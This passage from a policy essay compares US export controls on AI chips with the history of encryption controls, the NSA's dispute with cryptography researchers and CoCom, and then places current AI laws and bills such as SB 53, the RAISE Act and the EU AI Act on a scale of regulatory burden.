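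Critics reply that the shortage gives China a reason to build its own industry. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that controls often boost Chinese research and self-reliance, and that China has retaliated by limiting minerals used in chips and complaining to the World Trade Organization. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as proof that better methods can make up for weaker hardware. But DeepSeek's H800s were powerful American chips that the first rules happened to allow, which makes the example less clear.

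Chinese developers are moving towards domestic chips. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for the later training of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. This is an important step, but later training usually takes much less compute than the first stage, so it doesn't prove that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's throughout. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of the shift. Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of H200s while Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that selling more American chips would not end the effort.

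Both arguments can be right over different periods. Chip controls may slow Chinese AI for several years but leave the United States with less influence once Chinese factories can supply the home market. How soon that happens depends largely on the limits on chipmaking equipment, which is harder to copy than a chip design. Using the chip controls to gain time therefore requires protecting the equipment controls as well.

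### What differs from encryption, and what recurs

A smuggled chip supplies only one buyer, whereas a single leaked copy of PGP could be duplicated for the whole world. If smugglers obtain a tenth of the chips China wants, China still lacks the rest. Chips also wear out, become outdated and need electricity and cooling. Chip controls can therefore have an effect for years despite extensive smuggling, while export controls could not keep a published encryption program inside the United States for even a few months.

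Controls on AI chips have faced the same problems that weakened the encryption rules, even though chips are physical goods. Companies designed products just inside the limits, such as 40-bit browsers under the encryption rules and the H800 under the chip rules. In both cases, exporters lobbied for larger markets and argued that foreign suppliers would fill any gap. That argument was stronger for encryption, since hundreds of foreign firms already made encryption products. For advanced AI chips, Huawei is the main alternative inside China, and it has struggled to meet demand.

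The United States also depends more on its allies for chips than it did for encryption software. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology, but it needs other governments to inspect warehouses, share customs records and stop local firms from selling substitutes. Chatham House warns that Washington's repeated changes of policy make it hard for these partners to plan. A Malaysian data centre operator that borrowed to serve Chinese customers in 2025, when this was lawful, may now have empty buildings. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

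Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought since 2022 if there had been no controls, how hard Huawei would then have worked on its own chips, or whether American developers would have had fewer chips as a result. Comparing China before and after 2022 doesn't answer these questions, because demand for AI chips rose sharply after ChatGPT was released, seven weeks after the first controls. The records are better evidence that a particular route was in use than of the effect of closing it.

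### When export limits reach ordinary customers

The original chip limits barely affected people in the United States. An American university could buy H100s without a licence, and chatbot users had no reason to know the limits existed. Encryption controls affected ordinary Americans more, because companies often sold the weakened export versions of their products at home too.

Closing gaps in the export controls means collecting information about more customers. The January 2026 rule already required exporters to list remote users in China and seven other countries, and in companies based there. To obey the November rule, a data centre must know the ultimate parent of each large customer. It can't identify the Chinese-owned customers without asking the others too, and a Singapore company with Chinese investors may have to explain its ownership. In principle, small customers fall below the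 limit of 12 million TPP, but several with the same parent can exceed it together. Enforcement therefore creates some of the customer records that make compute monitoring a privacy problem, even though the rule formally covers hardware shipments.

These customers had little warning. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, under a law that exempts export rules from the usual public comment beforehand. The November rule also took effect at once, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Keeping the rules secret until publication gives buyers less time to stockpile chips, but it also meant that data centres signed contracts with customers before learning whether they could serve them.

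## Rules that lasted and how historians explain them

The American limits on AI chips have changed almost every year since 2022. Encryption export rules have changed more slowly since 2000, mostly by becoming lighter. The Commerce Department still regulates encryption exports, and few exporters now fight over the rules, but many accounts treat them as gone. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, includes the "end of export controls" in its timeline.

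### Encryption rules now in force

The formal default is the same as in 1996. *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, requires exporters to get a licence to send controlled encryption to any country except Canada. But a broad exemption in BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* covers most products, on terms that depend on the product and the buyer.

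For most ordinary products, the manufacturer decides which legal category the product belongs to and ships it immediately, without needing permission. Ordinary mass-market software needs no report, but the manufacturer reports a product for a narrower market by 1 February of the following year. According to BIS's *Annual self-classification*, the report is a spreadsheet with 12 columns in which each product appears only once. A company with nothing new to add can send an e-mail saying so.

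Encryption chips and code libraries, which other firms build into their own products, need a one-time review, as do high-capacity network equipment and some network-analysis tools. The manufacturer answers a technical questionnaire and may export after 30 days unless BIS has refused, though BIS can pause the 30 days to ask questions. Reviewers at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based, also see each request. The manufacturer can usually ship to buyers in certain favoured countries, mostly close allies, as soon as it has filed. For the more sensitive products, it must also report twice a year what it sold and to whom.

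BIS's *When a license is required* has a chart showing which combinations of product and buyer still need a licence. An exporter needs one, for example, to sell police radios, quantum cryptography or tools for breaking into networks to a government outside the favoured countries. The exemption does not apply to countries that the United States embargoes or accuses of supporting terrorism, and a company cannot use it to show controlled source code to their citizens, wherever they live. When control of commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept encryption designed for military use on the munitions list.

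Officials reached this arrangement in steps. After the January 2000 reform, BIS (2002) let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review. BIS (2010) then replaced most of those reviews with an online registration and a yearly report, which BIS has since dropped for ordinary mass-market software. The table compares the present rules with those the Bureau of Export Administration issued in December 1996.

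| Case | Who had to act, and when, in 1996 | Who must act, and when, now |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software | The maker asked for a review before exporting, which could take 7 days for 40-bit products | The maker classifies the product itself and ships at once, usually without reporting it |
| 56-bit products without key recovery | The maker first filed a plan to develop or sell key recovery products, then renewed its permission every six months | The maker follows the ordinary rules for that type of product |
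| Encryption chips and code libraries with longer keys | The exporter applied for a licence and allowed 40 days, unless the product had key recovery | The maker files a request and waits up to 30 days |
| Source code free to everyone online | The author needed a licence | The author does nothing, or sends an e-mail if the cipher is non-standard |
| Sensitive products for foreign governments | The exporter applied for a licence | The exporter applies for a licence if the government is outside the favoured countries |
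| Embargoed countries | The exemptions excluded seven countries | The exemption excludes all embargoed countries |
| Official estimate of paperwork | Half an hour to 40 hours per response | 5 minutes to 7 hours per response (2006) |

"Non-standard" here means a secret or unpublished method that no recognised standards body has approved.

The paperwork took little time or money. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (1996) estimated that 3,000 exporters would spend 7,720 hours on the 1996 rules, about two and a half hours each. GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997) puts industry's paperwork cost at $591,850 and the government's cost at $1 million for 13 staff in the 1998 fiscal year. A key recovery plan took 40 hours to write, and each progress report took 8. But the bureau had not estimated what companies would spend to design and market products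 with key recovery, the part of the bargain they most disliked.

Ten years later, with key recovery gone, the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2006) estimated 4,507 hours of paperwork for the whole industry, which little more than two full-time employees could do in a year. The department wanted the forms approved, so it had a reason to estimate low, but five times as many hours would still be a small burden.

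Officials have largely stopped trying to delay the spread of strong encryption, but they still use the controls to watch the commercial market. The NSA still receives technical descriptions of new network equipment and encryption chips before many foreign customers can buy them. Nobody outside the government can say how useful this is, because the agency does not publish what it does with the information.

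The government has kept its legal argument too. The current regulation repeats, almost word for word, the 1996 claim that officials control encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not because of the ideas it expresses. Officials who wanted stricter rules would already have a legal argument for them.

### The dispute over research, 1977 to 1980

One control on encryption relied on consent, and it faded well before the export rules changed. Leung (2019) traces it to the NSA's attempts to control academic research in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* In 1977 the NSA told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), that federal law gave it exclusive control over work on cryptography. Weingarten challenged the claim and the NSA dropped it, but the NSF agreed to let the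 NSA review grant proposals. The NSF also warned that the results the NSA feared often came by accident from theoretical computer science, so reviewing proposals could not catch them all.

That July, the NSA employee Joseph Meyer sent his letter to conference organisers, calling encryption methods "modern weapons technologies", but several universities publicly supported their speakers. In 1978 the agency put a secrecy order on an invention by Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher, as it had on the Wisconsin professor's. It withdrew both orders after public protests.

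The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued publicly in a 1979 speech that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications. The American Association for the Advancement of Science replied with a resolution against restrictions. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, learned that the NSA wanted to fund the cryptography in a research proposal he had submitted to the NSF. He thought this threatened the independence of universities and prepared to go public, until Inman phoned to apologise and called it a mistake.

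At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group on whether the government should restrict publication. The group rejected compulsory limits and proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10 percent of the papers.

The arrangement's weakness became clear when Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, wrote a paper on faster encryption methods. The NSA asked Xerox to suppress it and Xerox agreed, but a reviewer who objected put a copy on the internet. The agency then withdrew its request. By then universities were teaching cryptography and companies were hiring graduates, so the NSA could no longer deal with just a small group of people who mostly knew one another.

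Leung and Vermeer interpret these events differently. Vermeer sees the talks with academics as a success, because both sides agreed that the government had a legitimate interest and agreed on how far it could go. He thinks the agreement later collapsed partly because officials stopped working with people outside government. Leung describes the NSA as losing the fight and slowly accepting that it could not restrict research. Merkle's case supports Leung, since a single objector was enough to defeat the control. More meetings would probably not have kept everyone silent, even if they had kept most researchers friendly.

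Voluntary restraint worked better in biology. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. Vermeer cites a participating scientist's account that everyone observed the pause. The biologists had proposed it themselves, expected it to end and feared the same accident. The cryptographers had no such fear, since Inman was worried about harm to the NSA's own work. The biologists' agreement still had limits. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, despite his government's rules and earlier warnings from other researchers.

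### Markets, courts, technology and lost trust

The National Research Council's 1996 committee finished its work before the export controls collapsed, so it was recommending a policy rather than explaining an outcome. It concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and advised the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. Its main reasons were that companies and citizens needed protection from spies and thieves, and that foreign suppliers would provide it if American ones could not. The January 2000 rules came close to following its advice.

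Leung also emphasises markets, but adds bargaining power. She compares aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as contests between the state, companies and researchers. In her model, the state is important at first because it provides money or expertise. Companies then take over and look for customers abroad, while the state tries to stop the technology from spreading. She finds that this conflict between companies and the state grew in all three cases but did not always end the same way.

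In her account, the difference is whether companies need the government as a customer. Nearly all aerospace companies depend on government contracts, including newer ones such as SpaceX, so Congress could restrict satellite exports against their wishes. Encryption companies earned most of their money from private buyers, so they had less to lose by fighting officials. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three technologies that differ in many other ways. A satellite, for example, is much harder to copy than a program.

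Vermeer puts more weight on lost trust. He compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and argues that controls last when the people concerned agree on what the technology should be used for. Officials lost that agreement on encryption by pressing ahead over the objections of companies and researchers. He also notes that encryption was the only one of the four without a physical component that governments could easily control.

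Congress never passed the bills to free encryption exports, and no appeals ruling against the export rules survived. The bills and lawsuits mattered because officials feared losing. Vermeer overstates the role of both by also crediting "legislation and First Amendment court cases" with weakening the controls. Leung makes a similar mistake when she counts Bernstein's lawsuit as a victory for researchers without mentioning that the appeals court withdrew its opinion.

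The order of events helps to weigh these explanations. Free, strong encryption was on the internet from 1991, but the controls lasted almost nine more years, so easy copying alone did not end them. The government relaxed the 56-bit limit in September 1998, eight months before the appeals court ruled for Bernstein, though he had already won in a lower court. Distrust of the NSA went back to the 1970s, when IBM cut the length of the DES key by more than half at the agency's insistence, and many people suspected that the agency wanted to be able to break the cipher. The export controls remained for two decades after that suspicion arose.

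The biggest change during the 1990s was the growth in the number of customers for encryption. Demand for secure connections from banks, shops and millions of households gave large companies a reason to lobby and Congress a reason to listen. This demand best explains when officials gave in. The copying of encryption software explains why they had little to lose by doing so, and distrust helps explain why companies rejected the compromises officials offered, such as Clipper.

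Leung's and Vermeer's comparisons lead to different expectations for AI chips. Private companies buy most of the chips, so Leung's argument suggests that chipmakers will resist controls as encryption companies did, and Nvidia's lobbying fits this. Vermeer's argument suggests that controls on chips have a better chance than those on encryption did, because chips are physical. He is less hopeful about model weights and advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends on stopping the spread of a file. In 2019, three years before the first chip limits, Leung predicted that the government would use export controls to gain more influence over AI. This supports her model, but it does not show whether the limits will hold.

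### CoCom and the value of allies

A much stricter set of controls lasted for most of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 members and worked for 45 years to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Sastry also led the 2024 paper that makes the case for governing compute.

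Galeev and Sastry also describe CoCom's weaknesses. No treaty bound its members, and only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. The early control lists even included typewriters. In the worst known case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned arms maker supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s. Norway's trade ministry listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian factory, and its Japanese counterpart registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers adjusted the software at Soviet sites until 1984, and Soviet submarines became quieter. The United States punished both companies, but Galeev and Sastry found no other evasion that drew such a strong response.

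Galeev and Sastry also describe how the Soviet Union wasted what it obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. Some of the Soviet lag would therefore have existed without any controls, which makes CoCom's effect hard to measure. Later in the article, they call its results mixed, despite their earlier verdict.

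CoCom's advantages are mostly missing today. Its members faced a common opponent that sold few computers abroad. China has a large export industry, supplies minerals that chipmakers need and has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC. Galeev and Sastry conclude that controls need allies and a way to track goods after sale. They quote a former head of BIS, Eric Hirschhorn, who compared acting alone to "damming half the river". The encryption rules have some foreign support, since the regulation cites American obligations under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control agreement that followed CoCom.

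### What the surviving rules have in common

The encryption rules that survived apply to manufacturers and exporters, and users have no duties. A reseller can rely on the manufacturer's classification. Most duties take hours, and most require a company to notify the government rather than ask permission. Where a company must wait, the waiting period is fixed, and it can proceed if BIS doesn't respond. Licences and bans apply to named products, governments and countries. The most unpopular feature of the old rules, a limit on the strength of ordinary customers' encryption, is gone.

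Some lasting rules, such as CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, do not fit this pattern. CALEA has cost hundreds of millions of dollars and affects everyone with a telephone, yet regulators later extended it to the internet. It applied to a fairly small number of companies that the government already regulated, and Congress offered money for the changes. Local telephone companies could not lose customers to a foreign rival that ignored the law. A costly control can survive if companies can pass on the cost and their customers can't easily leave.

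CoCom is a different kind of exception because it required permission and sometimes forbade sales. Its members accepted this for decades because they agreed on the danger. The old munitions licences for encryption also lasted about half a century, mainly because few civilians wanted encryption. Voluntary review of research papers was the opposite case. It took little effort, involved only giving notice and affected few people, but those who ignored it faced no consequences.

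These cases suggest that low costs and simple notice requirements help a rule last, but neither is necessary or sufficient. A strict rule can last if the regulated companies have nowhere else to sell, if someone compensates them, or if nearly everyone fears the same thing. A light rule needs some penalty for companies that ignore it.

Admiring rules because they lasted is also risky. Companies may tolerate the yearly encryption report because it has so little effect. The 40-bit limit was harder to keep partly because it gave intelligence agencies something valuable. A legislator who copied only the surviving encryption rules could end up with an uncontroversial law that prevents no harm.

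### AI laws and bills on the same scale

AI laws and proposals range from requiring companies to publish a document to making them stop work altogether. Each row of the table gives the closest encryption rule, judged by what companies must do, not by how dangerous the technology is.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 | Closest encryption rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Notice | In force since January 2026 | Yearly product report |
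| New York's RAISE Act | Notice | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly product report |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Notice, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | One-time technical review |
| EU AI Act | Notice and safety duties, with power to restrict sales | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 | 30-day review that BIS can refuse |
| US control on model weights | Licence to export | Withdrawn | Licences for certain users and countries |
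| Licences for large training runs | Permission before training | Proposals only | Munitions licences |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 | None |

The state laws look most like the encryption rules that lasted. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws apply to a few rich companies and not to users, and both have penalties, unlike the voluntary review of the 1980s. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest, so a developer might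 find it cheaper to pay the fine than to reveal an embarrassing failure.

These laws have an advantage over encryption reporting because outsiders can read a company's published safety framework and check whether the company follows it, whereas encryption spreadsheets go only to the government. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits will cost more than filling in a form, and they recur every year, while an encryption product normally needs one review. The small number of companies and their large revenues suggest that they can afford the audits. Whether the audits reveal anything will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see.

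Like the encryption reviews, the EU AI Act lets most products reach customers unless officials object, but it gives officials more power. Developers of models above the training threshold must notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These larger penalties give companies more reason to comply, but also more reason to fight in court or delay a European release. How the act fares will depend on how often the Commission uses its strongest powers.

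The January 2025 control on model weights is harder to classify. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it required authorisation to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to a broad set of countries. It also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with chips made using American technology. The control resembled the surviving encryption licences in several ways. It named destinations, applied to a handful of developers, exempted some exporters and did not cover published weights. Companies already wanted to keep closed weights secret, so it required little that was not already in their interest.

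The control on model weights ended for reasons that had little to do with weights. It was part of the worldwide chip rule, which the Trump administration refused to enforce. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS planned to repeal that rule formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September. BIS repealed it in November. Nobody learned whether the control on weights would have prevented theft or evasion. A separate rule on closed weights might last longer, but a rule against publishing weights would be much more like the failed controls on free encryption software.

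Proposals to license large training runs are closer to the old munitions licences, and in one way stricter, because those licences governed exports and not what Americans could build at home. If a regulator had 30 days to object and silence counted as approval, developers would face something like the encryption review that companies have accepted for more than 20 years. That default works for encryption because one wrongly approved product does limited harm. If a single model could help someone cause a pandemic, a regulator would want the opposite default, with no training or release until it gave approval. Developers would then complain, as encryption exporters did in 1990, that an official could stop them by doing nothing.

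Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest measure. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with warning traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Encryption offers no direct precedent, because the United States never banned strong encryption at home. The closest it came was in 1997, when the FBI asked Congress to require built-in access to every encryption product, and Congress did not do so.

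The bill lacks most of the features that helped other controls survive. It would forbid work that large companies value highly, and foreign developers could continue unless their governments adopted similar laws. Nuclear controls were also severe and have lasted since the 1940s, as the bill's supporters could point out, but they covered physical materials that could be counted, and Vermeer notes that people had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Surveys and speeches cannot easily produce the same agreement about AI. Vermeer says a serious incident might change that, but that even then a pause would probably need trusted organisations to turn public alarm into agreed rules.
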